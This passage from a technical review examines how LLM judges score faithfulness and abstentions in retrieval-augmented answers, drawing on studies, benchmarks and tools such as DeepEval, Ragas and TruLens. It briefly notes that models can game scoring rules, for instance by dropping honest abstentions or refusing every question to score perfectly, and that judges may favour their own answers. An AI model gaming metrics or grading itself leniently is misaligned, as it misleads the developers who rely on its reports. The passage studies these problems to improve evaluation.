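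None of the methods in the table asks a language model for a verdict, and the figures measure only how well each method detects errors, not whether it can identify the type of error. Bouke suggests that the change in a sentence's probability when a passage is removed could help identify the type. The probability should fall if the sentence relies on the passage, but could rise if the sentence contradicts it.

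### Absence of evidence

A prompted judge needs a clear rule for when to call a claim contradicted. In *LLMpedia*, the judge may choose "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with the claim. If the evidence doesn't mention the matter, the verdict must be "insufficient". In the prompt's example, the claim is that a school was founded in 1920. Evidence that it was founded in 1850 refutes the claim, but evidence that it is in Paris and teaches art is insufficient.

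Saeed and Razniewski warn that without this rule a judge treats "the evidence does not mention X" as "the evidence refutes X". The reported rate of false claims then rises although the articles haven't changed. When about 1 per cent of claims are contradicted and 30 per cent are unaddressed, mislabelling one unaddressed claim in 25 as refuted would double the refuted share.

The judge sometimes broke the rule, so a program changes "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". This changed 2.3 per cent of the "refuted" verdicts. The program could also erase a real contradiction, for example if the judge correctly explained that the source gives 1850 and does not mention 1920.

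A human expert reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind. The expert agreed with 93.9 per cent of the "insufficient" verdicts, 87.9 per cent of the "supported" ones and 81.8 per cent of the "refuted" ones. On a smaller sample with evidence from other websites, agreement on "refuted" was 70 per cent. Saeed and Razniewski explain that the judge's verdicts differ from people's most often over whether evidence contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it.

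The judge may be worse at this than the 81.8 per cent agreement rate suggests. If the published totals are right, the expert considered only 24 of the 99 claims refuted, so at least 9 of the judge's 33 "refuted" verdicts (27 per cent) were wrong. The agreement rate implies 18 per cent.

Errors in the "insufficient" class could matter even more. If about 6 per cent of those verdicts are wrong, the errors make up 1.8 per cent of all claims in the random sample, more than the 1.2 per cent that the judge labelled refuted. Some of these errors may be missed contradictions, so the true rate of contradictions could be between about 1 and 3 per cent.

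The rule is also too strict for some lists. Suppose a shop's policy reads "We deliver to France and Italy", and an answer claims that the shop delivers to Spain. The policy doesn't mention Spain, so the verdict under the rule is "insufficient". But most customers would assume the list is complete and conclude that the shop doesn't deliver there. A developer who wants the judge to read lists this way has to say so in the prompt.

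### Claims that are partly right

A single sentence can contain a point that the source supports, one that it contradicts and one that it doesn't address. The judge in the clinical study gives one of four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. Zhang and colleagues gave the judge three rules for mixed and doubtful cases.

A sentence counts as contradicted if any part of it contradicts the source, even if the rest is correct. For example, a sentence might correctly give the shop's 30-day return period but contradict the source by adding that the shop refunds shipping fees. This rule suits medicine, where one wrong dose can make an otherwise correct sentence dangerous.

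The judge must also decide whether a claim overstates a point in the quotation or adds a new one. Overstatement includes turning "may consider" into "should", extending advice for one group of patients to everyone, and presenting an association as a cause. In one addition, the quotation recommends counselling about low-dose aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, and the claim adds that treatment starts from 12 weeks of pregnancy. The quotation gives no starting date, so it supports only part of the claim. Of the 3,145 claims that their quotations neither fully supported nor contradicted, 2,725 (87 per cent) were additions.

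When the judge can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. The prompt applies this rule to choices between full and partial support, and between partial and no support, but doesn't mention the choice between "not supported" and "contradicted". Applied literally to that choice, the rule would favour "contradicted", whereas the *LLMpedia* judge would have to choose "insufficient".

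Labelling schemes also classify overstatement differently. If a guideline says that doctors may consider a drug and an answer says that they must prescribe it, Zhang and colleagues' judge would normally label the claim partially supported. In RAGTruth, the same claim fits the definition of a subtle conflict, because "must prescribe" differs in severity from "may consider". Contradiction rates from the two schemes are therefore not comparable.

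The study also shows that "not addressed" depends on which text the judge sees. Zhang and colleagues took 2,607 claims that were partially supported by a quotation but added something to it, and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search all the guideline sections that the answering model had read. In 2,453 cases, or 94 per cent, it found text to back the whole claim, including what the quotation had left out. A program confirmed that the text appeared in the guideline, but the same model judged whether that text was sufficient.

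Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91 per cent of them and the other on 89 per cent. This is good evidence that the judge can separate full from partial support, but it doesn't show whether the judge recognises contradictions, because the comparison merged "contradicted" with "not supported".

### Dates, names and sources that disagree

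Two different dates or numbers don't always contradict each other. A school is founded only once, so a source that dates the founding to 1850 contradicts a claim that it happened in 1920. But the same school can have 80 pupils in 1850 and 200 in 1920. If a shop accepts returns within 30 days, "you can return the shoes after 14 days" is correct, while "the return period is 14 days" contradicts the policy. If a report from 2023 names a company's chief executive and an answer names someone else as the current one, both can be right, so the judge needs the date of the report.

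Similar wording can also refer to different things. In the clinical study, a claim that reuses the quotation's words for a different drug, group or condition counts as not supported rather than contradicted. This distinction is harder to make when two things share a name. Saeed and Razniewski searched for evidence by subject name alone, and they mention that Dresden is both a German city and a place in the United States. If the search fetched the page on the German city, a judge could wrongly mark a true statement about the American one as contradicted. Instructing the judge to confirm first that both texts are about the same place would help.

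Sources can also conflict with each other. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a model's memory and a retrieved passage, between two passages, and between different kinds of source, such as a text and a database. A conflict with the model's memory is simple in principle, because the judge should ignore it. But when the search fetches both a shop's old return policy and its new one, none of the judge's three labels fits the claim that customers have 30 days to return an item. With a fourth label for conflicting sources, the developer would know to find out which policy is current.

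### The Eval-Pair Matrix

To measure how often judges catch contradictions, researchers need to know where the contradictions are, so Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted them. They took questions whose answers appear in at least two retrieved passages. For each question, a language model picked one fact the answer depends on and rewrote every passage that contained it. In one example, the model changed the rise in attendance at WNBA (US women's basketball league) games in Caitlin Clark's first season from 48 per cent to 35 per cent.

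Other changes swapped names, dates or causes, or reversed who had won a trial. Each altered set of passages had to pass five checks:

- The new value is of the same type as the old one.
- The change affects the answer to the question.
- All the altered passages agree with each other.
- No trace of the original value remains.
- The original passages contradict the new claim.

Of 300 questions, 275 passed. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered every question using the altered passages. About half of the answers repeated the planted claim. In the rest, the models avoided it, gave both values, refused to answer or reported that the passages were inconsistent.

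The same three models then judged all the answers against the original passages, with no indication of what had changed. GPT-5.4 separately labelled which answers had adopted the planted claim. The table shows how often each judge flagged those answers.

| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
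| Gemini | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The judges also located the contradictions well, citing an altered passage as evidence for 94.0 to 98.5 per cent of the answers they flagged. They did worse when an answer gave both the original and the planted value, flagging 67 per cent of these compared with 85 per cent of the answers that gave only the planted value.

The real catch rates may be somewhat higher, because a human reviewer looked at nine of the apparent misses and found that in three the answer hadn't really adopted the planted claim. But these contradictions were unusually clear, since each concerned a fact central to the answer. Judges would probably miss errors like the one about ultrasounds more often.

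Selvam and Ghosh mainly wanted to know whether a model overlooks errors in its own answers. The table alone can't settle this, because the three models wrote different answers and some were harder to judge. They therefore compared the judges on the same answer. For an answer *a* by model *g*,

Δ(a) = Y(g, a) − ½ × [the sum of Y(j, a) over the two other judges *j*],

where Y is 1 if a judge flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. If Gemini flags its own answer and only one of the other two judges does, Δ is 1 − ½ = 0.5. A judge that is lenient towards its own answers would have a negative average.

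The average across all answers that adopted a planted claim was −0.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval −2.7 to +1.7), which rules out a large general leniency for these three models on this task. The averages for single models were −3.8 for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini. Gemini caught more errors than the other judges in everyone's answers, so its figure doesn't mean that it is especially strict with its own. Such differences in strictness largely cancel out in the overall average.

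On answers that avoided the planted claim, models flagged their own work 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. The reviewer checked 25 flags on such answers and found that most were correct, though they looked like false alarms: 22 pointed to a different error, 2 were on answers that had adopted the planted claim after all, and 1 was unclear. Most of the apparent false alarms were on refusals and answers that reported inconsistent passages. An answer can describe the altered passages accurately and still be wrong about the originals.

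The experiment measures whether judges detect contradictions, but not whether they can tell them from missing information, because the judges had only one flag for both. In one of the 22 errors, an answer attributed a lease-accounting rule to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Grok flagged it because a passage credits the rule to a different body, which is a contradiction, and because no passage connects the commission's recent changes to the rule, which is missing support.

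## What should a judge do when an answer says the source does not settle the matter?

The refund answer ends by stating that the policy does not specify whether sale items are covered. This last sentence is correct, but it fits none of the three relations between a claim and a source. Some tools lower an answer's score for such a sentence, some raise the score, and some ignore the sentence. This inconsistency comes partly from people using the word "uncertain" for three different things.

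### Three kinds of uncertainty

| Kind | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Statement about the source | "The policy does not say whether sale items are covered." | Read the whole policy to see whether it settles the question |
| Hedged claim | "Refunds probably arrive in five days." | Look for support for "five days", as with any other claim |
| Undecided verdict | A judge puts the probability that the policy supports a claim at 50 per cent | Ask a stronger judge or a person |

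Even if a refund policy gives no timing, a customer who reads "probably five days" will expect the money within about a week. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, therefore instructs a judge that a hedge does not cancel a claim. Under this rule, "I don't know, but refunds usually take five days" is a claim, even though it begins like an abstention.

An answer should keep any hedge that the source contains. If the policy said that refunds "usually" take five days, an answer without "usually" would claim more than the policy does. But a judge shouldn't mark an answer down just for sounding unsure, as model judges often did in 2024. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an experiment in which five models compared answers with a reference answer, with and without added phrases such as "I'm not sure". Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0 per cent of GPT-4's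 correct answers without the phrases and only 47.8 per cent with them. Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8 to 91.8 per cent, and human judges based their verdicts on the content. These models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to hedging. A developer can test a judge by adding hedges to a few answers known to be correct and checking whether its verdicts change.

An undecided verdict means that the judge is unsure, not that the source lacks relevant information. Tools often treat it as equivalent to "not addressed", although a judge can be quite certain that a policy doesn't mention refund times. DeepEval, an open-source library for testing AI applications, has an "idk" verdict, which a blog post by the developer eyanpen, *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, defines as meaning that the source has no relevant information. Mastra, a toolkit for AI developers,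 uses "unsure" for claims that the judge can't verify.

DeepEval's hybrid mode has a "borderline" result, which is closer to real uncertainty. In this mode, the decision model Jev answers one yes/no question about each claim. According to DeepEval's documentation, the claim counts as truthful if the probability of "yes" is above 0.65, contradictory if it is below 0.35, and borderline in between. A borderline result could mean that the source doesn't address the claim, or that it contains relevant information that is hard to interpret.

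### Why a literal support test fails

The Ragas documentation gives no separate rule for abstentions, so its ordinary support test applies to them. The refund policy doesn't state what it leaves out, so a judge that looks for a supporting passage will reject the honest abstention as well as the invented refund time.

To check an abstention, a judge has to look for a passage that would prove it wrong. Let R(D_j, q) be 1 if passage D_j settles question *q*, and 0 if it doesn't. An abstention on *q* is correct only if no passage settles the question:

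A(q) = 1 − max over j of R(D_j, q).

Neither sentence of the policy settles the question about sale items, so R is 0 for both, A is 1, and the abstention is correct. The second sentence does settle the question about shipping fees, so R is 1 for that sentence, A is 0, and an abstention would be unnecessary. As with ordinary claims, it may take two passages together to settle a question.

This test needs more information than an ordinary support check. The judge needs the question that the answer declined and the entire source, because one overlooked passage can make the abstention wrong. The risk of a false match also grows with the length of the source, as it does in support checks. If the judge wrongly finds an answer in 5 per cent of irrelevant passages, and these errors are independent, it will accept a correct abstention only about 60 per cent of the time when it checks ten passages.

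The wording of the abstention matters too. Suppose a search step fetched two paragraphs of a ten-paragraph policy. A judge that sees only those two can confirm "the passages I found do not mention sale items" but not "the policy does not mention sale items", because the other eight paragraphs might mention them.

### When silence means "no"

The rule that Saeed and Razniewski gave their judge, never to treat silence as a contradiction, is too strict when a source is complete. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the condition. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. If the evidence doesn't mention something, the answer is "no" only when the evidence is complete for S(E) and

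S(q) ⊆ S(E),

meaning that the evidence covers everything the question asks about. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

One example is the question of whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had a certain phrase in its title. If the official index of all papers doesn't contain the phrase, the answer is no. If the evidence is only the top 20 search results, or a complete index of the main track alone, the answer is unknown. Likewise, if a shop's list of delivery countries is complete and leaves out Spain, the answer "the page does not say whether you deliver to Spain" is an unnecessary abstention.

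Min and colleagues wrote 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same question and listed facts, and differed only in the coverage of the evidence. They gave these pairs to three fairly small models, at first without explaining the rule.

| Model | Said "no" when the evidence didn't cover the question | Said "unknown" when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% |
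| Gemma 4 12B | 76.0% | 0.9% |

Stating the rule in the prompt improved overall accuracy, but sometimes reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Haiku's unjustified "no" answers fell to 13.3 per cent, while its unjustified "unknown" answers rose to 19.6 per cent. The models did worst when the type of document was the only sign that a list was incomplete. Across the four main prompts, they correctly answered "unknown" in at most 28 per cent of those cases.

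The problem also appeared with real lists of conference papers. When Haiku was told the rule and asked to reason step by step, it recognised 98 per cent of the cases in which a complete list covered only one of the two collections. It recognised 28 per cent of the cases in which the list held only some of the titles from both collections.

Min and colleagues tested models that answer questions, not judges, and larger models may do better. But a judge checking an abstention must also decide whether a list in the source is complete. If it treats a partial list as complete, it will reject an honest abstention on the grounds that the source settles the question.

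### Four scores for the same answer

The refund answer has one supported sentence, one contradicted sentence, one that the policy doesn't address, and one honest abstention. Let *s*, *c*, *n* and *a* be the numbers of each, here all 1. Four scoring rules then give four different results:

| Rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions count as unsupported | s / (s + c + n + a) | 1/4 |
| Abstentions are left out | s / (s + c + n) | 1/3 |
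| Abstentions count as faithful | (s + a) / (s + c + n + a) | 2/4 |
| Only contradictions lose points | (s + n + a) / (s + c + n + a) | 3/4 |

At DeepEval's default pass mark of 0.5, the answer would fail under the top two rules and pass under the other two, even though the customer would receive the same false statement about shipping fees in either case.

The rules differ even more in the behavior they encourage. Suppose a developer changes the prompt, and the model replaces the invented refund time with "The policy does not say when refunds arrive". This is clearly an improvement. If the model instead keeps the invented time and drops the honest sentence about sale items, the answer becomes less informative.

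| Rule | Original answer | Invention replaced by an abstention | Abstention dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions count as unsupported | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Abstentions are left out | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Abstentions count as faithful | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Only contradictions lose points | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

If a judge counts abstentions as unsupported, a model scores no better for admitting a gap than for inventing a detail, and it can raise its score by not mentioning the gap. If only contradictions lose points, the model gains nothing by removing an invented detail that the source doesn't contradict. Leaving abstentions out of the score or counting them as faithful rewards the model for admitting the gap instead of inventing a detail.

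If the judge leaves abstentions out of the score, an answer that only abstains scores 0/0, so the tool needs a special rule for it. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) warns that a model that refuses every question scores 100 per cent if abstentions count as faithful.

### What the tools do

By default, DeepEval counts a claim as truthful unless it contradicts the source, so the refund answer would score 3/4. This avoids penalising honest abstentions, but it also lets invented details through. In eyanpen's example, a system gave a detailed technical answer about mobile networks, although the search had fetched little more than tables of contents. Almost no claim can contradict a table of contents, because it contains so little information. The judge labelled all 20 claims "idk", and the answer scored a perfect 1.00.

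Developers can change this with the `penalize_ambiguous_claims` setting, which is off by default. With it on, "idk" verdicts lose points and the same 20 claims score 0.00. But the setting penalises an invented detail and an honest abstention equally if the judge labels both "idk". The refund answer would then fall from 3/4 to 1/4. It would score 2/4 if the judge correctly labelled the abstention as agreeing with the policy. The setting can also lower the scores of good summaries. In another of eyanpen's examples, a judge labelled a general statement "idk" because the source gave the details behind it but not the statement itself.

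DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent about the default. It defines a truthful claim as one that does not contradict the source, but the FAQ on the same page says that a true claim missing from the source "still counts as unfaithful". A developer who read only the FAQ would expect invented details to lower the score.

The library also has a mode in which Jev judges the whole answer with three questions: whether the source supports every claim (weight 2), whether the answer is free of contradictions (weight 1), and how much of the answer is grounded (weight 1). If an answer were entirely invented but contradicted nothing, and Jev answered all three questions correctly with full confidence, the score would be (2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.25. The same answer would score 1.00 in the default mode.

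Other tools treat invented details more strictly. Like DeepEval, Mastra has a separate verdict for claims that the judge can't verify, but it divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims, so unverifiable claims lower the score. The evaluation company LayerLens tells its faithfulness judge not to penalise a refusal when the source is insufficient, and has another judge decide whether the refusal was appropriate.

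TruLens, another open-source evaluation library, has two versions of its groundedness score. Both split an answer into sentences, remove trivial ones such as "Hi", have a model rate how well the source supports each remaining sentence, and average the ratings. The standard version counts every abstention as grounded, so it would give the top rating to "The policy does not say whether sale items are covered", but also to the false statement "The policy does not say whether the shop refunds shipping fees".

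The other version also takes the user's question. According to TruLens' *Feedback Template Reference*, it uses one prompt to detect abstentions and another to check whether the source can answer the question. An abstention gets a low score if the question is answerable and counts as grounded if it isn't. If the customer had asked only about shipping fees, this version would penalise the false abstention.

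But the function takes a single question for the whole answer, and people often ask several things at once. Suppose the customer asks how long the return period is and whether it applies to sale items, and the policy answers only the first. If the judge calls the combined question answerable, it will penalise the answer for correctly saying that the policy doesn't settle whether sale items are included. If it calls the question unanswerable, it will accept an answer that abstains on the return period, even though the policy states it.

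### How refusals can reverse a comparison

*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a phone or tablet. To test whether models stayed within their sources, the study gave them relevant guideline passages for 2,989 questions. It counted contradictions and unsupported additions as unfaithful, but not omissions or refusals, because a model that declines to answer "invents nothing".

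Finding a judge that followed this definition was difficult. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations and failed the study's validation checks. The hallucination detector Lynx also flagged them, so GPT-5 reread every answer Lynx had flagged and sorted the flags by cause. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 4 under its original prompt and under a new one that discouraged it from sending people to a doctor instead of answering. It leaves out a few flags GPT-5 couldn't classify.

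| Cause of the flag | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 51 | 44 |
| Unsupported addition | 28 | 55 |
| Omission | 63 | 26 |
| Refusal | 27 | 7 |
| Total | 169 | 132 |
| Contradictions and additions only | 79 | 99 |

The new prompt made the model more faithful judging by the total, but slightly less faithful judging by contradictions and additions, because the model answered more questions and sometimes went beyond the passages. The rise from 79 to 99 could be due to chance, but the near doubling of unsupported additions probably isn't. GPT-5 alone sorted the flags, so the exact counts depend on how it classified them.

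### Scoring each part of a question

Mohammadi avoids the problem of combined questions by scoring each part separately. The study has five scenarios about UK immigration, international education and software, each with a three-part question. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for admission, what English test score is required, and whether an average of 70 per cent is enough.

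The model being tested gets a short text as reference material. Each scenario has six versions of the text: one for each part alone, one for parts one and two, one for parts one and three, and one for all three. This gives 30 cases, in which the material covers 50 parts and leaves 40 uncovered.

Some versions can lead a model to an unjustified conclusion. In a scenario about the UK's health surcharge for migrants, one text says that the user must pay the surcharge and that family members have the same right to healthcare as the main visa holder. The text doesn't say what the payment covers, but a model might still conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

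A judge gives each part one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | Does the material cover the part? | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answers from the material only |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answers, but adds an unsupported claim |
| Unnecessary withhold | Yes | Doesn't answer |
| Correct withhold | No | Makes no claim |
| Unsupported claim | No | Makes a claim |
| Refusal | Either | Declines for reasons of safety or policy |

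An answer can point out a gap in the source in any way, or not mention it at all. A claim that goes beyond the source counts against the answer even if it is true. Advice counts as a claim only if it states a fact. The judge gives refusals a separate verdict because otherwise a model that refused more often would look more careful.

If the customer in the refund example had asked about each point separately, the sentence about the return period would count as a correct answer, the refund time as an unsupported claim, and the sentence about sale items as a correct withhold. The false statement about shipping fees is harder to classify, because no verdict specifically covers answers that contradict the material.

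### The effect of one instruction

Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much older Llama 3.1 8B, collecting five answers per case from each. The default prompt supplied the reference material without saying how to use it. The other prompt added a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover part of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the judge. The percentages below exclude refusals.

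| Result | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with a claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

Without the instruction, both models filled most of the gaps from their own knowledge. Adding that one sentence nearly eliminated the problem, which suggests that they could recognise the gaps. With the instruction, Llama also left 7 per cent of the covered parts unanswered. The results varied by subject. Under the default prompt, Haiku made claims about 40 per cent of the uncovered parts in a scenario on family rights, but 97 per cent in one on automating job applications.

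### Answers that strengthen the source

With the instruction in place, the models rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining errors overstated the material. For example, the material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, but one answer gave 6.5 as the score needed. When asked about job sites' terms of use, a model turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". Under Mohammadi's rules, such changes count as added claims, as does changing "may" to "will" or "most" to "all".

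Models strengthen wording in other tasks too. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and a model's paraphrase stated it as the cause. The models changed the degree of certainty in 12.5 to 75.3 per cent of sentences, depending on the model and the task. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of medical sentences after one round of paraphrasing and 40 per cent after five.

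People often disagree about whether such a change has occurred. Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare the certainty of original and rewritten texts in 240 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.25, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-5.4 mini, the judge that produced the percentages above, correlated better with the average human rating than a typical participant did (0.47 compared with 0.34). It is therefore a reasonable substitute for one person, though a single person's label is unreliable.

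### Three rounds of hand labels

Mohammadi checked the judge by labelling three samples of 30 parts without seeing its verdicts.

| Round | Judge | Parts with the same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge without the "answer plus claim" verdict | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Judge with that verdict | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Claude Haiku 4.5, with more detailed rules | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
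| 3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, same rules and answers | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Both disagreements in the first round were about answers with an extra claim, which the rules didn't yet cover. Adding a verdict for these answers made the labels more informative but much harder to agree on. Of the twelve disagreements in the second round, Mohammadi attributed five to mistakes in the hand labels and three to claims the judge had missed, and considered four borderline. These led to the rules on advice, paraphrase and strengthened wording.

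Most disagreements in the third round were again about added claims. Mohammadi reread the ten disagreements with Haiku and decided that the judge had missed three strengthened answers, the hand labels had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases, the judge's reading was better in two cases, and two were borderline. Both the person and the judge could easily tell whether an answer addressed a part of the question, but they had trouble deciding whether it slightly overstated the material.

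### Ragas and correct withholding

Mohammadi also ran Ragas on 20 of the hand-labelled responses, of which 15 contained at least one unsupported claim and five were clean. Mohammadi's judge matched the hand labels on 19 of the 20. Ragas matched them on 15, but only because it scored every response below 1 and so flagged all 20. Its balanced accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as a tool that flags every response without reading it. Changing the threshold didn't help, because no threshold separated the clean responses from the others.

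Ragas counted everything that wasn't in the material as unsupported, including advice, calculations from figures in the material, and "I don't have that information". Mohammadi doesn't report how much each contributed to the low scores, so abstentions may account for only some of them. The conclusion that Ragas is unsuitable when the source is incomplete and the model should withhold an answer seems right, though it rests on only five clean responses.

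### Changing the judge

When Mohammadi replaced Haiku with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge of the same answers, the scores changed considerably.

| Answers | Parts handled correctly: Haiku judge, Sonnet judge | Covered parts with an added claim: Haiku judge, Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, default | 54%, 30% | 25%, 56% |
| Llama, default | 44%, 32% | 26%, 41% |
| Haiku, instructed | 99%, 90% | 2%, 17% |
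| Llama, instructed | 87%, 81% | 8%, 19% |

Under the default prompt, the Haiku judge scored Haiku 10 points higher than Llama, with a 95 per cent interval of 1 to 19. The Sonnet judge scored Haiku 2 points lower, with an interval from 11 points lower to 8 higher. A team choosing between the two models would have found a statistically significant lead for Haiku only with the Haiku judge.

Sonnet found more added claims than Haiku did in both models' answers, so the Haiku judge was probably too lenient in general. The difference was larger for Haiku's own answers, which could mean that Haiku favours its own writing. But the two models write differently, and Haiku's answers may contain more of the subtle additions that only Sonnet noticed. The hand labels don't show how common added claims are, because the two judges' agreement with them differed by only two parts out of 30.

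The effect of the added instruction, by contrast, hardly depends on the judge. With Sonnet as the judge, the instruction reduced the share of uncovered parts with a claim from 85 to 2 per cent for Haiku and from 93 to 9 per cent for Llama.

Mohammadi calls the study a pilot, and its size limits how far the results apply. One person wrote the cases, reference material and rules, and supplied all the hand labels. The study tested two models, neither among the strongest available, and both judges came from Anthropic. Haiku's near-perfect score with the instruction suggests that the cases are too easy to separate better models.

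## Can judges recognise an abstention and tell whether it was right?

To score an abstention, a judge has to decide whether the response abstains and whether the source contains enough information for an answer. The examples below use the shop policy that allows returns within 30 days and doesn't refund shipping fees.

| | Answer abstains | Answer makes a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Source settles the question | Unnecessary abstention: "The policy does not say whether the shop refunds shipping fees." | Justified answer: "The shop does not refund shipping fees." |
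| Source doesn't settle it | Honest abstention: "The policy does not say whether sale items are covered." | Unsupported claim: "Refunds arrive in five days." |

One wrong decision can reverse the verdict. For example, a judge that overlooks the rule on shipping fees will mistake an unnecessary abstention for an honest one.

### Noticing that an answer abstains

"The policy does not say" is easy to recognise as an abstention, but models often abstain less directly, by asking the user for a missing detail, correcting a false assumption, or answering only half of the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts all of these as abstentions. If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, asking for the weight is an abstention.

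AbstentionBench tests models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. That is too many to check by hand, so a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response abstains. To validate this judge, the researchers labelled 300 responses themselves. They used half to refine the judge's prompt and the other half to compare three judges.

| Judge | Accuracy | Share of abstentions recognised | Share of "abstention" verdicts that were right |
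|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 77% | 96% |

The table suggests that the judges make different errors. The published rates imply that Llama 3.1 8B mistook about 9 per cent of non-abstentions for abstentions, compared with about 2 per cent for GPT-4o. All three judges missed at least a sixth of the abstentions. The table doesn't show which judge is best, because with 150 test responses, each accuracy is uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

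A judge in a working product might do worse than the one in AbstentionBench, because it has no label for whether the model should abstain. The AbstentionBench prompt gives the judge the dataset's label, with a warning that it may be wrong. A judge that relied on this label would tend to read a vague reply to an unanswerable question as an abstention.

### Refusals, hedges and answers

In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied replies that include both a statement that information is missing and an attempt to supply it. Their system, also called MARO, uses several model calls to answer questions from 245 Korean policy reports. One question asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service. MARO replied that the material didn't give the figure, then gave the city's spending on ordinary bus services in 2019 and 2020.

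Khoeurn and colleagues call such a reply a *hedge*. In their usage, the word means acknowledging missing evidence and then offering related or insufficient information, not adding "probably" to a claim. They warn that a hedge with another year's figure can mislead a reader as much as a confident wrong answer. A simple program sorts the replies by their wording:

- *Refusal*: the reply contains the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and is shorter than 400 characters.
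- *Hedge*: the reply contains that phrase but is longer, or it contains one of seven other phrases, such as the Korean for "cannot be found".
- *Answer*: any other reply.

Six reviewers gave 80 verdicts on whether replies to unanswerable questions had properly refused. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, recorded its own verdict in a separate field, which matched the reviewers' in only 45 cases (56 per cent). The wording rule matched theirs in 67 (84 per cent), so Khoeurn and colleagues used the rule instead.

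The evidence for the rule is weaker than this suggests. The 80 verdicts cover only 20 replies, ten from MARO and ten from a simple RAG system. The rule classified all ten of the simple system's replies as refusals and none of MARO's, so a program that checked only which system wrote each reply would also have matched 67 verdicts. The simple system's prompt also prescribed the phrase that the rule looks for. The rule could do much worse on replies worded more freely. Nobody checked how well it separates hedges from answers.

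The judge may have confused whether the reply refused with whether refusing was appropriate, because its field was called "abstention_correct", which could refer to either. One of the human reviewers made this mistake and had to rate the unanswerable questions again.

### How two labels can reverse a comparison

If a judge can only choose between "abstained" and "answered", someone has to decide which label a hedged reply gets. The table shows how the rule classified replies to 10 unanswerable and 90 answerable questions in the first of three runs. The guarded version of MARO replaces an answer with a refusal if a final check finds too little support for it.

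| System | Unanswerable: refused / hedged / answered | Answerable: refused / hedged / answered |
|---|---|---|
| MARO | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 89 |
| MARO with guard | 7 / 3 / 0 | 11 / 1 / 78 |
| Simple RAG | 10 / 0 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 72 |

We can score each system by balanced accuracy, which here averages the share of unanswerable questions it abstained on and the share of answerable questions it answered. If hedges count as abstentions, MARO scores (9/10 + 89/90)/2 = 94.4 per cent. If they count as answers, it scores (0/10 + 90/90)/2 = 50 per cent.

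| System | Hedges count as abstentions | Hedges count as answers |
|---|---|---|
| MARO | 94.4% | 50.0% |
| MARO with guard | 93.3% | 78.9% |
| Simple RAG | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The order of the three systems reverses between these columns, although the replies are the same. A developer who saw only one column would have a misleading picture of MARO, whose replies usually acknowledge that information is missing but rarely end there.

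There were only ten unanswerable questions, so a single reply to one of them changes balanced accuracy by five points. MARO hedged on eight of them in the second run and seven in the third. If hedges count as abstentions, MARO led the simple system by 4.4 points in the first run and 0.6 in the second, and trailed it by 5.6 in the third. If hedges count as answers, MARO scored 50 per cent in all three runs. The reversal also depends on using balanced accuracy. When all 100 questions count equally, MARO chose correctly between answering and abstaining 98 times in the first run if hedges count as abstentions and 90 times if they count as answers, compared with 82 times for the simple system.

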